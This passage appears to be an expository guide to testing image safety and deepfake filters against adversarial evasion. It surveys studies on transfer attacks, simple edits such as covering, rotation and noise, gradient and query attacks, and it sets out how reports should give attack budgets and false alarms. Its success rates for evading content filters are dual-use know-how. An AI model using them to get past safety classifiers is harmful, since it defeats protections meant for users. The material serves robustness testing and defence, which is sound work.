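The 2023 DUMB study also tested six simple edits, including blur, visible noise and a black square. Across three tasks with 336 comparisons each, a simple edit beat an optimised attack 79, 81 and 101 times, or in 24% to 30% of cases. These wins were concentrated where the substitute and target networks had different designs. The simple edits were not especially strong, but they don't get weaker when the tester chooses the wrong substitute. The most successful edit, the black square, may have hidden the object. The study included no rotations or shifts.

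*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 240 classifiers and about 130,000 evaluations, and added nine kinds of training on altered pictures. The attack designed for transfer was again the most effective, while two common gradient attacks had success rates below 5% in about a quarter of evaluations. The added training made a classifier more vulnerable in 20.53% of assessments, mostly to attacks that were weak to begin with.

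Marchiori and colleagues emphasise that 61% of these setbacks occurred in two cases where both the network design and the class ratio differed. But those two cases make up half of the pairings, so the excess is modest. The clearer result is that setbacks were rare when everything matched, which means someone who tested such a defence only with full access could easily miss them. All the networks use designs from 2015 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current filters.

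Transfer can also work very well. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested projected gradient descent against five detectors of manipulated faces. The success rate was 99.6% with full access and 89.8% when the attack images were made using a different detector. It fell to between 65% and 67% on faces from another dataset. This last test is easier for the attacker than it sounds because both detectors were still trained on the same data. The success rate also counts every wrong answer after the attack, and the detectors were much less accurate on the second dataset even before the attack.

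The success of a transfer attack also depends on the substitute model. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared 36 models and found that attacks made on adversarially trained models transferred better. A successful transfer attack reveals a real weakness in the filter, but a tester whose attack fails may just have chosen an unsuitable substitute.

A tester who can see the target's scores can often do better by querying it than by using a transfer attack. In tests on 11 ImageNet classifiers in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), the strongest transfer attack left average accuracy at 17.7%. With 120 queries per step, four of six score-based methods left it between 12.1% and 16.7%. With 60 queries per step, the best score-based method left it at 21.3%, so the advantage depended on the number of queries.

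### Why a developer should still use the weights

For pixel noise, white-box gradients usually find worse cases than any other method. In the UnsafeBench tests, random noise barely affected the conventional open filters, while projected gradient descent fooled them almost every time. A developer who tested only random noise would have thought those filters almost perfectly robust. Gradients also take little compute for the developer, who can test many more pictures than an outsider with limited queries.

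Real evaders use simple edits such as rotation, visible noise and covering, and a gradient attack can't replace a test of those edits. It is still useful because evaders could change methods, and because it shows how much noise it takes to reverse a decision, which helps a developer compare versions of a filter.

A developer also has to check that the attack software works. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of 102 gradient attacks, each with the same query budget. An attack's score measured how close it came, across a range of noise limits, to the best result from any attack. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Differences between libraries often came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A weak implementation can therefore make a filter look robust even when the gradients are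 fine.

To test against pixel noise, a developer should therefore run at least two good gradient attacks and check the results with a gradient-free search. For rotations and shifts, the sweep should be the main test.

### What a failed search leaves open

A search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy and a lower bound on the attack success rate, because untried settings might still fool the model. If the set of settings is small and finite, such as every whole-pixel shift up to six pixels, the tester can check them all and get exact values. For continuous ranges, only a certificate can rule out failures between the tested points.

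Random tries do limit how common the failures can be. If all $k$ tries on a picture fail to change the decision, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share of settings that would change it is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

The limit is 26% for ten tries and about 1% for 300. A picture that passes a worst-of-10 test could therefore still fail at a quarter of the allowed rotations and shifts. Even 1% could be enough for someone who keeps trying to evade the filter.

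When testers run several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each picture before averaging. Let $r_{ia}$ be 1 if the filter is right about picture $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ pictures,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a r_{ia} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ia}.$$

The left side is accuracy against an attacker who can choose the best attack for each picture, and the right side is accuracy under the single most effective attack. If two attacks each fool the filter on 30% of pictures, with no pictures in common, the left side is 40% and the right side is 70%.

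### What a test report should state

Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims that include the attacker's access, down to whether queries return scores or only the top label. For a filter tested with rotations and other simple edits, a report needs at least the following:

- The transformations, including how the software fills gaps at the edges. Changing the filling moved one CIFAR-10 model's grid accuracy by 19 points.
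- The range of each parameter and the spacing of the grid. Cinà and colleagues warn that a success rate at one limit may not hold at another, so results at several limits are better.
- The number of queries per picture, and whether the search stopped at its first success. Zheng and colleagues report both the average and the median, which is useful because pictures far from the decision boundary take many more queries.
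- Any similarity limit and how the tester calculated it. For rotations and shifts, direct caps on the angle and shift should take its place.
- The datasets, who labelled the pictures, and how many the filter flagged before any change.
- False alarms on harmless pictures, both before and after the same transformations.

The number of queries also limits which tests a tester can run. A full grid on 1,000 pictures takes up to 775,000 queries, more than the roughly 600,000 used in the 2026 audit of three commercial services. Worst-of-10 takes 10,000 for the same pictures. Stopping at the first reversal saves queries only on pictures that fail, because a picture that passes needs the whole grid.

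False alarms matter because a filter that flagged every picture would have an attack success rate of 0%. Lowering the threshold can make a filter look more robust because it then flags more pictures, including harmless ones. An informative result might read like this invented example: "The filter flagged 94% of 1,000 unsafe pictures before any change, and 81% stayed flagged under all 775 rotations and shifts. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 2% of 1,000 harmless pictures before any change, and 7% under at least one of those transformations."
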